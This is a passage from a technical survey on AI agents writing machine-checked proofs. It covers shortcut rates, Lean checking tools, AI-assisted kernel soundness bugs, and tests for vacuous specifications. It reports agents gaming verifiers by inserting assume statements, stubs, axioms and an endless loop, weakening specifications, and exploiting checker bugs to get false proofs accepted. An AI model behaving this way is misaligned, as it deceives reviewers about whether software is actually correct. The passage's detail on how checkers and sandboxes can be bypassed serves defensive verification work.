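The same inspection found that flawed specifications were a more frequent problem, and these were not the models' fault. About 9% of the specifications behind the successful outputs were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Some models gave trivial solutions to weak specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues considered those solutions correct. An agent that proves exactly what the task states has not taken a shortcut, even if the statement is nearly empty.

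Antoneac and colleagues tested whether detailed guidance can reduce assumptions. They ran agents with their skill on three versions of a doubly linked list. The index version keeps the list's items in an array, while the other two rely on existing library code:

| List | Agent | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines of code | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Codex 5.2, high effort | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
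| Index | Claude 4.6, high effort | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Index | Claude 4.8, maximum effort | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Index | Claude 4.8, maximum effort | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6, high effort | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6, high effort | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Two of the six runs needed no assumptions. In an earlier session without the skill, Claude had reduced the number of `assume` statements for the index version from 75 to 11, while the researchers repeatedly pointed out what it had missed. Verus was already reporting "0 errors" with those 11 still in the file.

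This is not enough to credit the skill. Two of the four runs that used it on the index version ended with more than 11 `assume` statements, and the runs that ended with none used a newer model at a higher effort setting. The tasks also differed, because the earlier session aimed to prove a longer list of properties. The prompt for the 50-minute run also asked for "a full demonstration", but the 40-minute run had no such request and still ended with no `assume` statements. A fair test would give the same model the same task with and without the skill, several times each.

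The number of assumptions can also fall because the specification requires less. The specification in the 50-minute run did not state exactly where operations place items in the list, whereas the 40-minute run proved exact positions. Assumptions also differ in importance. Claude 4.6's single axiom for the index version covered `link`, the function that connects neighbouring items, and trusting one such function can matter more than a dozen assumptions about minor details.

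### How time and scoring change the rate

The two runs without assumptions or axioms took 40 and 50 minutes, while the others took 10 to 20. This fits the idea that agents use assumptions to finish early, but the longer runs also used the strongest model, which could also explain the difference. In Vero, a longer limit would probably have led to fewer stubs. It might also have led to more disallowed axioms, since agents would have reached more obligations on which to try `native_decide`.

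The Verus training paper counts a task as solved if Verus accepts any one of up to 600 attempts, on the grounds that Verus identifies correct proofs without false positives. That reasoning holds only if shortcuts are filtered out first. Suppose a model cannot write a genuine proof of a claim but has a 1% chance per attempt of writing a shortcut that Verus accepts. Without a filter, it would have about a 63% chance of being credited with a solution after 100 attempts, and about a 99.8% chance after 600.

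According to the paper, a model trained on accepted outputs without the filter tends to cheat more and more, because each round of training teaches it the shortcuts that passed in the previous one.

Agents also need an honest way to report that a task is impossible. If a grader gives credit only for proofs, an agent given a false statement can only fail or find a shortcut. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui et al., 2026) describes a system that coordinates several AI agents working on one Lean proof. If an agent suspects that a statement is false, the system tries to disprove it, and a successful disproof is a valid result. With Claude Opus 5, the system disproved 22 of 1,550 statements (1.4%) from eight benchmarks. Vero also accepts proofs that a specification is faulty, but nobody has measured whether accepting such proofs makes shortcuts less common.

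The rate of shortcuts also depends on how hard the tasks are, because an agent that can prove a claim has little need for a shortcut. Li and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents, without the researchers' own system, now solve all 189 tasks in VERINA and 69 to 71 of the 77 in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms. A shortcut rate measured on VERINA would therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave on a large repository that they cannot finish.

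### Ordinary development

These rates may be too high or too low for ordinary software development. Benchmarks probably produce more stubs, because they stop an agent after a fixed time, whereas a developer can ask it to continue. They probably undercount changed specifications. In Vero, the benchmark's creators supply the specifications and the agent cannot alter them. In an ordinary project, one agent may write the program, the specification and the proof. If the proof fails, the agent can weaken the specification, and the repository may contain no approved version to compare it with.

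A development team can measure its own rate instead. The natural denominator is the number of theorems the agent reported as finished, since a stub that it openly lists as remaining work misleads nobody. The team would count how many of those theorems depend on a stub or an unapproved axiom. It would separately count how many of them had their statement changed after someone approved it, because a theorem with a changed statement can still have a clean axiom report.

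## Which tools expose an unfinished or dishonest proof?

A team that wants to measure its own rate needs checks that the agent cannot influence. Lean's guidance on validating proofs describes four, from weakest to strongest. The two strongest use separate programs, lean4checker and comparator. The first runs stored proofs through the kernel again. The second compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy of its statement and can also run nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

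| Check | What the reviewer does | What it catches | What it trusts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Runs `lake build` and looks for errors and warnings | Gaps in the theorem's own proof | The authors of all imported files | Stubs in other theorems, and all added axioms |
| Axiom report | Runs `#print axioms` on the theorem | Stubs and axioms anywhere the theorem depends on | Lean's record of what the kernel accepted | Theorems that never went through the kernel |
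| lean4checker | Rechecks the stored proofs | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | The kernel and the format of the stored files | Misleading statements and kernel bugs |
| comparator with nanoda | Supplies a trusted statement and the submitted proof | Changed statements and hostile code in the build | The trusted statement, the sandbox and at least one of the two kernels | A trusted statement that is itself wrong |

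### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

How many of these checks a reviewer needs depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's guidance calls a proof honest if its author is trying to write a valid one, even if the author makes mistakes or uses a buggy tactic. It calls code malicious if it is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. Unreviewed proofs and programs from AI systems count as malicious.

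An AI agent that tries many proofs and keeps whatever Lean accepts can end up exploiting a bug in Lean without intending to deceive anyone. A model exploited a similar gap when it inserted the endless loop into a Verus program. A reviewer who has not read the code cannot rule out something similar, so the checks have to work even against a deliberate attack.

Building a file is also risky, because Lean runs tactics during the build and they can do anything the user's account permits, such as changing other source files or the Lean installation. Lean's documentation warns that building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the whole system, after which no further check can be trusted.

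### Rechecking the stored proofs

A build without warnings and a clean axiom report are enough to check honest work. But both rely on Lean's record of which theorems the kernel has accepted, and a metaprogram (a program that generates or manipulates Lean code) can tamper with that record. For example, it can use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel has never checked, and the axiom report for that theorem can still look clean.

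lean4checker catches this. When Lean builds a project, it saves the finished definitions and proofs in `.olean` files. lean4checker reads these files and replays everything in them through the kernel, which rejects an invalid proof that was only written into the record. With the option `--fresh` it also replays all imported files. That can take much longer, because it does not run in parallel.

The tool has a new name. The notice on its old page, Lean's *Deprecated*, explains that every Lean release since 4.28.0 includes it as `leanchecker`. For a project whose main file is `Bank.lean`, the command is:

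```
lake env leanchecker --fresh Bank
```

Because `leanchecker` uses Lean's own kernel, it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. It also assumes that the `.olean` files are well formed, so an attacker could subvert the checker with a malformed file. Lean's documentation still recommends running it automatically on every change to a project, to protect against bugs and deter simple attacks.

### Why the statement needs its own file

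A file can pass all three of these checks and still mislead a careful reader. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example like this one:

```lean
local instance natAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem one_add_zero : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for the rest of the file. The theorem `1 + 0 = 0` then means that one times zero is zero, which is true, and its proof is valid. According to Rute, such a file passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report. Even the commands that display a theorem show `1 + 0 = 0`. In a large submission, that first line could be thousands of lines away from the theorem.

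The reviewer therefore has to write the statement in a file that the submission cannot affect. Lean's *Comparator* calls this file the challenge:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean, written by the reviewer
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_restores (balance amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance := by
  sorry
```

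The `sorry` is harmless, since only the statement matters here. The agent submits a second file, `Solution.lean`, that repeats the definition and the theorem and supplies a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorem to check and the axioms it may use:

```json
{
  "theorem_names": ["withdraw_restores"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "enable_nanoda": true,
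  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

comparator then works through five steps:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which code can read the file system but can write to little beyond the project's build folder.
2. It exports the finished definitions and proofs from each build to a separate format, because reading `.olean` files directly would expose comparator to crafted ones.
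3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the submitted proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel and, if the reviewer has enabled it, through nanoda.

The third step would expose the trick with the plus sign, because the two statements look alike but refer to different additions. It would also expose the submission that replaced the conclusion of `withdraw_le` with `True`, and one that changed `withdraw` to make the theorem easier. The fourth step would reject Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed an axiom created by `native_decide`.

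These guarantees hold only under conditions that a reviewer can easily break. The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings must be trustworthy. The sandbox must be secure, and the recommended command works around one known weakness in it. The reviewer must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file during compilation. Opening the submission in an editor with Lean running also breaks this condition, because the editor processes the file in the background. A reviewer who wants to look at it first can use a plain text viewer or a separate machine.

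### When the agent also writes the program

In the example above, the reviewer supplies `withdraw` and the agent only proves something about it. Often the agent has to write the program as well. The challenge then contains a definition hole, which is a definition whose body is `sorry`, and comparator checks much less. It confirms that the submitted definition has the right name and type, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check.

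A solver can exploit a definition hole in Lean. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, and expect the answer `True` or `False`. If the solver answers with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent, comparator accepts it. Lean therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every solution that fills a definition hole.

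The shortest-path submission in Vero worked in much the same way, since it defined its answer as whatever satisfied the specification. Comparator's guarantees would not exclude it, because they cover the logical definitions but not `implemented_by` or the compiled program. A grader therefore has to search the source for such attributes separately.

### How a grader applies these checks

An automatic grader needs to control everything except the agent's own work. Vero's grader does this by copying the submission into a fresh version of the repository. The benchmark lean eval divides each task into files that the solver may edit and files that it may not, as Lean explains in the instructions:

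| File | Who controls it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `Challenge.lean` | The benchmark | States the theorem |
| `Solution.lean` | The benchmark | Passes the solver's theorem to comparator |
| `config.json`, `lakefile.toml` | The benchmark | Settings for comparator and the build |
| `Submission.lean` and its helper files | The solver | Contain the proof |

The solver doesn't write `Solution.lean`, the file that comparator treats as the solution. It is a fixed bridge to the theorem in `Submission.lean`, so proving a different theorem in `Submission.lean` gains the solver nothing. Solvers may import several large libraries that the problem statements may not, which keeps those libraries' definitions out of the statements.

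A software project can adopt the same layout. The agent may edit the proofs and, if necessary, the programs, while the specifications and build settings stay in files that only a person can change. Before each check, the pipeline restores the protected files from an approved copy, because a rule in the agent's instructions does not stop it from editing them. The build settings need this protection as much as the specifications do, because anyone who can change the settings can turn off the warning for stubs or replace an imported library.

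The pipeline should then compare each theorem's axioms with a list of permitted ones, because a list of forbidden names can go out of date, as happened with `native_decide` in Lean 4.29.

Graders for university courses face the same problem on a smaller scale. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* compares students' theorems and functions with an instructor's versions. Because this comparison runs in the same process as the student's code, the autograder confirms each result with comparator.

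### An option that permits stubs

Many pipelines use a faster check than comparator. Axiom Math offers one as an online service, documented in *verify_proof*. The user sends a candidate proof and a formal statement with a stub in it. The service checks that the candidate proves that statement and, by default, that it uses only the three standard axioms. In the documentation's example, the required statement is `2 = 2`, but the candidate proves `1 = 1`. Lean gives no errors because the candidate is a valid theorem, but the service returns `okay: false` and reports the mismatch.

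The option `permitted_sorries` lists theorems that may remain unproved, which is useful while an agent is still working on helper lemmas. The service still checks the statement of a listed theorem, but it ignores all errors and disallowed axioms in the proof. Suppose a reviewer lists `withdraw_le` so that the agent can work on the main theorem first. If the agent later submits a proof of `withdraw_le` that contains a failed tactic or relies on the false axiom `withdraw_lt`, the service will not report the problem.

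The service gives the same error message for failed proofs and explicit stubs because both contain `sorryAx`, and permitting one permits the other. Axiom Math also suggests using the option to allow `native_decide`, which explains why it covers axioms. A list written for harmless stubs can therefore let in a broken proof or a contradiction. The service also silently ignores listed names that do not occur in the code, so old entries can stay on the list and take effect if an agent reuses a name. The final check of a finished project should use an empty list.

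Even with an empty list, the service trusts the Lean process in which it runs the candidate. Axiom Math acknowledges that a sufficiently creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid, and it does not plan to fix this. It refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation. Lean's definition of untrusted code includes any AI-generated proof that nobody has read.

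### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A false proof also got past the strongest check in Lean's guidance. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no stubs. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, and an older version of nanoda accepted it too.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account of the incident at length. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's development to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. The underlying logic was sound, but the C++ kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of type definition. Lean's usual processing catches the error before the definition reaches the kernel,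 so only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug.

The nanoda bug was unrelated to the kernel bug. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and it was fixed about a week before the kernel bug was reported. Kumar's proof avoided detection by using each bug where the other checker would have noticed a problem. According to skybrian's quotations, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models have only recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

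In the release notes for version 4.32.2, Lean's developers confirmed that the kernel bug could also make comparator accept a false proof, and urged anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean (Lean, 2026). They concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. But it works only if both programs are up to date.

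### How independent are the checkers?

The Collatz proof was one of several cases in which AI models helped to find kernel bugs that summer:

| Fixed in | Who found the bug | Did nanoda accept a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported, but comparator was not affected |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only versions with the second bug |
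| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | No, it rejected both false proofs |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | No, its code does not use the faulty component |

comparator resisted the first bug because an attacker could exploit it only from a program running in the same process as the kernel. As Lean (2026) pointed out in the notes for 4.32.1, such a program already has simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

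The fourth bug is the most troubling for anyone who relies on two checkers, because in August nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean (2026) described the bug in the notes for 4.33.1 as a mistake in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a statement. The attacker in July had needed to combine two unrelated faults, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped that attack.

A third checker would probably have helped, since the developers believe that lean4lean, the version of the kernel written in Lean, did not have this bug. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one, and has proved parts of it correct. However, lean4lean did have the July bug, because its code for that part of the kernel was ported from the official version. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore describes it as not really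 an independent implementation. Each checker had a bug that another did not, and nobody could have known in advance which combination would work.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, listed 36 of them in November 2026, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. It runs each checker on a collection of proofs, 97 of them invalid. Lean's kernel (version 4.35.0), nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, while nine other checkers accepted at least one. lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs. A checker with a perfect score handles the errors people have already thought of, but it can still have new bugs, as those of July and August were.

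The additional checking takes little processor time. In the Arena's measurements, Lean's kernel took about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda took 16 and lean4lean took 40. A project of ordinary size would take much less.

These bugs matter less for ordinary work than the headlines about Collatz suggest. The Lean Language Reference says in its notes for version 4.34.0 that the three August bugs require deliberately constructed input and do not affect projects that only build their own code. An AI agent that writes normal theorems and proofs is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But the people who found these bugs used AI models to find them, and an OpenAI agent used one of the bugs to produce two working false proofs. An agent under strong pressure to produce a proof could in principle do the same, which is a good reason to treat unreviewed submissions as Lean advises.

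People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well as Lean, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz incident.

### Equivalent checks in other tools

Rocq has close counterparts to two of Lean's checks. The command `Print Assumptions`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms and unfinished theorems that the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A separate program, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), rechecks the contents of a project's compiled files, much as `leanchecker` does.

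Dafny and Verus pass each claim to a solver and do not produce a proof that a second program could recheck, so their tools instead look for places where the source assumes something. The command `dafny audit` lists these places, including `assume` statements and lemmas marked `{:axiom}`, and the reader has to judge whether each assumption is justified. Verus has a stricter option, `--no-cheating`, which makes it reject ways of skipping a proof, such as `assume` and `admit`. That suits code that should contain no assumptions, but a project that has to trust an outside library needs a list of approved exceptions.

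None of these commands compares a specification with an approved version. A search for escape hatches would not reveal that a model had deleted `ensures` from a Verus proof, because the remaining code uses only normal parts of the language. Teams using Rocq, Dafny or Verus have to add that safeguard themselves, for example by restoring protected files before each check.

### A perfect result for an empty theorem

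Suppose a reviewer puts the theorem `withdraw_nonneg`, which holds whatever the program does, in the challenge file. A complete proof of it passes the build and the axiom report. `leanchecker` accepts the stored proof, comparator confirms that the statement matches the challenge, and both kernels accept the proof. These results are all correct, but none of them shows that the theorem is empty.

Lean's guidance lists this among the remaining risks. It advises anyone who doubts a statement to examine it and every definition it refers to, with particular attention to custom notation and type classes. Some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that ignores the file's notation. This shows exactly what the statement is, but the reader still has to decide whether it requires anything useful of the program.

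The word "trusted" can also mislead. The tool comparator treats the challenge file as trusted because the agent that wrote the proof could not change it. If another AI system translated the statement from English or Python and nobody read the result, the file is protected from tampering but may be as wrong as any other unreviewed translation.

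## How can a reviewer test whether a specification says anything?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write a theorem about a program in this general form:

∀*x*, *P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*))

The theorem under review states that for every input *x* that meets the precondition *P*, the output of the program *C* meets the postcondition *Q*. A reviewer can learn a lot about the theorem by changing one part and checking whether Lean still accepts a proof. The first four tests below do this, starting with the one that takes the least work.

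### Prove the theorem without the program

When Strelbytska and colleagues translated TLA+ descriptions into Verus, 1,380 of their translations verified with an empty proof. Lean has no exact equivalent, because it always rejects an empty proof script. A reviewer can instead use an automatic tactic that ignores the definition of `withdraw`. One such tactic is `omega`, which proves simple facts about whole numbers. It does not unfold definitions, so it treats `withdraw balance amount` as some unknown natural number:

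```lean
example (balance amount : Nat) : 0 ≤ withdraw balance amount := by
  omega   -- succeeds

example (balance amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance := by
  omega   -- fails
```

The keyword `example` states a theorem without naming it. The first example restates `withdraw_nonneg`, and `omega` proves it without using any information about the program. The second restates `withdraw_restores`. Its proof needs the line `unfold withdraw` before `omega`, so it depends on what `withdraw` computes.

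A short proof can still establish a meaningful property. `withdraw_restores` is meaningful, and it follows from a single library lemma, `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, which is about subtraction, the operation `withdraw` performs. `withdraw_nonneg` follows from `Nat.zero_le`, which applies to every natural number, whatever `withdraw` computes. To be certain, a reviewer can replace `withdraw` with a variable `f`, as in `any_function_nonneg`. The theorem is vacuous if it holds for every `f`.

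If `omega` fails, the theorem may still be vacuous. The theorem about the Raft-like protocol that never elects a leader needed a real proof.

### Substitute a wrong program

Swapping programs is easier if the specification is a property that any program can have or lack:

```lean
def NonnegSpec (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ balance amount, 0 ≤ f balance amount

def RestoresSpec (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
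  ∀ balance amount, amount ≤ balance →
    f balance amount + amount = balance

def alwaysZero (_ _ : Nat) : Nat := 0

example : NonnegSpec alwaysZero := fun _ _ => Nat.zero_le _

example : ¬ RestoresSpec alwaysZero := fun h =>
  absurd (h 100 30 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

`alwaysZero` empties the account at every withdrawal, but it meets `NonnegSpec`. It fails `RestoresSpec`, and the last line proves this with a balance of 100 and an amount of 30, since 0 + 30 is not 100.

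The reviewer should ask for a counterexample like this one even if the old proof breaks. A proof script can fail on a new program that meets the specification because the script's steps no longer fit.

`alwaysZero` is a crude error, and a specification that excludes it can still be weak:

```lean
def jackpot (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if amount ≤ balance then balance - amount else 9999
```

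`jackpot` leaves a customer who asks for more than the account holds with a balance of 9,999. It still meets `RestoresSpec`, which has no requirement for that case. A good set of wrong programs therefore includes, for each rule in the English description, at least one program that breaks it.

Software testers call this method mutation testing. Maji used a version of it on clinical-trial criteria that two models had formalised separately. Each mutant changed a specification's logic by making it always true or always false, shifting a limit, or reversing a comparison. A specification passed only if Dafny rejected every mutant. When the same model did both formalisations, the two results agreed on 54 specifications, and all 54 passed.

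They also all passed in the earlier version of the experiment, when both models shared one list of extracted facts, even though no mutant could have revealed a mistake in that list. Mutation testing measures whether a specification distinguishes between programs, but it can't show that the specification accepts the correct one.

### Find an input that meets the preconditions

A theorem whose preconditions contradict each other covers no inputs. One example rules this out:

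```lean
example : ∃ balance amount : Nat, amount ≤ balance :=
  ⟨100, 30, by decide⟩
```

Logicians call the pair 100 and 30 a witness. A witness should be an ordinary case from the program's real use. If the only witness anyone can find is a balance of 0 and an amount of 0, the theorem covers too little to be useful.

For the contradictory preconditions from earlier, the search fails, and `omega` can prove that it must:

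```lean
example (amount : Nat) (h1 : 100 < amount) (h2 : amount < 50) : False := by
  omega
```

The same test applies to assumptions in a structure or type class. A reviewer who tries to construct an instance of `SafeBank` soon finds that a withdrawal from an empty account can't reduce the balance.

Some verifiers can check for contradictions automatically. Dafny's option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` warns when an assertion was provable only because the assumptions before it contradict each other. In Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, the option `-wp-smoke-tests` tries to prove a false statement from a function's preconditions. If the proof succeeds, the preconditions are inconsistent. The same test also works inside a program, because any false statement is provable after an endless loop, such as the one a model inserted to satisfy Verus.

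Getting no warning is weaker evidence than having a witness, because the solver may have missed a contradiction. These options also don't help with `withdraw_nonneg`, which has no preconditions that could be contradictory.

### Prove that no program can meet the specification

This test is for specifications that are too strong. It can be expensive, because the proof has to exclude every possible program. Here is the earlier mistake in which a guard became a requirement:

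```lean
def RequireSpec (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ balance amount, amount ≤ balance ∧
    f balance amount + amount = balance

theorem no_program : ¬ ∃ f, RequireSpec f :=
  fun ⟨_, h⟩ => absurd (h 50 80).1 (by decide)
```

For a balance of 50 and an amount of 80, `RequireSpec` requires 80 to be at most 50, so no output is acceptable. When a specification concerns one call at a time, as this one does, a single such input is enough to show that no implementation can satisfy it. A round-trip specification relates the results of two functions, so the argument may have to consider both together.

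A finished proof that some program meets the specification makes the test unnecessary. The test is most useful when an agent has tried for hours to prove a theorem, or when another theorem assumes that some program meets the specification.

### A specification that settles every input

`RestoresSpec` is silent about withdrawals larger than the balance, and the original `withdraw` has no good answer for them. Both need to change. In the repaired version, `withdraw` returns an optional value, which is either `some r`, for a new balance `r`, or `none`, for a refusal:

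```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if amount ≤ balance then some (balance - amount) else none

def WithdrawSpec (f : Nat → Nat → Option Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ balance amount r,
    f balance amount = some r ↔
      (amount ≤ balance ∧ r + amount = balance)

theorem withdraw_correct : WithdrawSpec withdraw := by
  intro balance amount r
  unfold withdraw
  split <;> simp <;> omega
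```

The program returns `r` exactly when the amount is at most the balance and `r` plus the amount equals the balance. If the amount is at most the balance, only one number satisfies the right-hand side, so the program must return it. If the amount is larger, no number does, so the program must return `none`. The specification needs `↔` because with `→`, a program that refused every withdrawal would meet it.

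Wrong programs now fail, once they return optional values too:

| Program | Balance and amount | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 100 and 30 | `some 0` | `some 70` |
| `withdrawFaulty` | 200 and 150 | `some 200` | `some 50` |
| The original, which stops at zero | 30 and 100 | `some 0` | `none` |
| `jackpot` | 30 and 100 | `some 9999` | `none` |
| Refuses everything | 100 and 30 | `none` | `some 70` |

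A short theorem excludes all other wrong programs at once:

```lean
theorem only_one (f g : Nat → Nat → Option Nat)
    (hf : WithdrawSpec f) (hg : WithdrawSpec g) : f = g :=
  funext fun b => funext fun a => Option.ext fun r =>
    (hf b a r).trans (hg b a r).symm
```

Any two functions that meet `WithdrawSpec` return the same result for every input. Checking for this property is the strongest form of the wrong-program test, but it suits only tasks with one right answer. A specification for finding a shortest path between two points should allow any of several equally short paths.

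### The three kinds of evidence in Vero's audit

The audit in which agents found 38 defective specifications in Vero uses formal versions of some of these tests. Ye and colleagues write every specification *S* as a property of a program *p*, as `WithdrawSpec` is, where the "program" is the whole set of functions in a repository. The audit accepts a machine-checked proof of any of three claims. In the table, *c* is the reference program:

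| Claim | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference program violates a specification | ¬(*S*₁(*c*) ∧ … ∧ *S*ₙ(*c*)) | `withdrawFaulty` is the reference program and `RestoresSpec` is a specification |
| No program can meet one of the specifications | ¬∃*p*, *S*(*p*) | `RequireSpec` |
| No program can meet several specifications together, although each is possible alone | ¬∃*p*, (*S*₁(*p*) ∧ … ∧ *S*ₖ(*p*)), with ∃*p*, *S*ᵢ(*p*) for each *i* | "An excessive withdrawal leaves the balance unchanged" and "an excessive withdrawal returns 0" |

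In the last example, a customer with 30 who asks for 100 would have to end up with both 30 and 0.

A proof of the first claim does not show which side is wrong, because the fault may be in the reference program. Someone has to compare both with the original source.

Agents may fail to find such a proof only because they did not search well enough. So after repairing seven specifications for bitmasks, Ye and colleagues proved that the reference program meets each of them, which is stronger evidence than a second failed search for counterexamples.

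Even that proof does not show that a specification is correct. `NonnegSpec` passes all three parts of the audit: the original `withdraw` meets it, every other program does too, and it can't conflict with any specification that some program meets. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot show whether specifications are correct or complete.

### Testing a specification with random outputs

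Property-based testing checks a general claim on many automatically generated inputs. Feng and colleagues applied it to specifications before anyone had written a program. Each of their test cases has an input and the expected output, and Lean's testing library, Plausible, looks for a counterexample to three claims:

1. The input meets the precondition.
2. The postcondition accepts the expected output.
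3. The postcondition rejects every other output for this input.

To test the third claim, the system tries random outputs first and then small changes to the expected output. It flips Boolean values, shifts numbers slightly, and changes, removes or inserts items in a list. For the input 100 and 30, `NonnegSpec` accepts both 70, the expected output, and 71, so this test would immediately reveal the flaw.

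`RestoresSpec` passes for the same input because it accepts only 70. It fails for 30 and 100, where it accepts any output. To catch this failure, someone has to include an excessive withdrawal in the test cases, but they don't have to think of a wrong output.

Feng and colleagues ran these checks on the human-written specifications of two benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own test cases and no language model. In CLEVER they flagged the 18 entries mentioned earlier, one of them for a bug in a reference program. In VERINA they found 13 faults in nine minutes. Comparing specifications with the help of Aristotle, an AI prover, took about eight hours and raised the total to 16. Testing both benchmarks took less than a day on a laptop.

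Random testing missed most of the faulty specifications that AI agents later found in CLEVER. Many of these specifications probably fail only on inputs that the test cases do not include, such as a modulus of zero. Passing random tests is therefore little evidence that a specification is correct, but a counterexample is quick to check.

The test gives some false alarms because the third claim assumes only one right answer. A specification that allows a list in any order fails the test even when any order is acceptable.

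The method also missed some faults in specifications that the researchers' own system had written. Of these 188 specifications, seven passed review by a language model but were wrong or too strict. Random testing caught two of the seven. Three of the five it missed imposed a false limit that every test case happened to satisfy.

Claims that something exists are hard to test this way, because refuting one means checking every candidate. Often the theorem limits the candidates, for example to positions in an array, and Feng and colleagues then check them all. They also tried proving each test case formally, but found that it took too many resources, even for simple examples.

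Li and colleagues use random testing for a different purpose in Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks a theorem into lemmas and tests each one on random inputs before trying to prove it. If a lemma fails, the system discards the whole plan. According to Sosso and colleagues, the same tool found counterexamples to the correctness theorem for 10 CLEVER entries. This method tests the program and the specification together, so it can find false theorems but not weak ones such as `withdraw_nonneg`.

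### Postconditions that can run

`WithdrawSpec` contains "for every `r`", so Lean can't evaluate it directly on a proposed result. An executable postcondition expresses the same requirement as a computation:

```lean
def withdrawPost (balance amount : Nat) (result : Option Nat) : Bool :=
  match result with
  | some r => decide (amount ≤ balance ∧ r + amount = balance)
  | none   => decide (balance < amount)

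#guard withdrawPost 100 30 (some 70)
#guard !withdrawPost 100 30 (some 71)
#guard !withdrawPost 30 100 (some 0)
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the last two lines check that the postcondition rejects wrong answers. Unlike the earlier `#guard` lines, these test the specification without running `withdraw`.

Such tests are worthless if the executable version is wrong. In AuxSpec, Wang and colleagues therefore pair the executable version with the one meant for proofs and state a theorem that the two agree for every valid input and every output. One proof of this theorem replaces a separate proof for each test case. For 35.5% of the problems, Lean could derive the executable version from the one meant for proofs, which guarantees that they agree. The AI system wrote the remaining executable versions separately.

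Only 52.4% of these separately written versions passed all checks at the first attempt, compared with 98.1% of those that Lean derived. Authors should therefore state postconditions in a form that Lean can evaluate where possible.

AuxSpec's tests include negative cases as well as correct input-output pairs. A negative case is either an invalid input, which the precondition must reject, or a valid input with a wrong output, which the postcondition must reject. Only the negative cases can expose a vacuous postcondition, because it passes every positive test.

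The equivalence proofs caught errors that the tests had missed, but the theorem still holds if both forms contain the same misunderstanding. Nine of the 300 problems that experts reviewed had this fault.

Tests that take little compute also make it possible to train models to write specifications, because the training process can reward each specification that passes. After training, a model with 27 billion parameters produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 84.3% of the 300 problems, up from 14.3%. A specification counted as acceptable if it passed the tests and a review by language models, so the figure may include some specifications based on misunderstandings that the models share.

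### Comparing two specifications

A reviewer can ask someone who has not seen the specification to write a second one from the same English text. Comparing the two can expose mistakes that a test author would not think of. If Lean can prove them equivalent, any remaining mistake must be in both.

The exact form of the equivalence theorem matters. CLEVER's has this form, where *P* and *Q* are the two specifications, *f* is a program and *x* is an input:

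∀*f*, (∀*x*, *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x*, *Q*(*f*, *x*))

In words, every program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa. If no program can meet either one, both sides are false for every *f*, and the equivalence is true. The two specifications may otherwise have nothing in common:

```lean
def LessSpec (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ balance amount, f balance amount < balance

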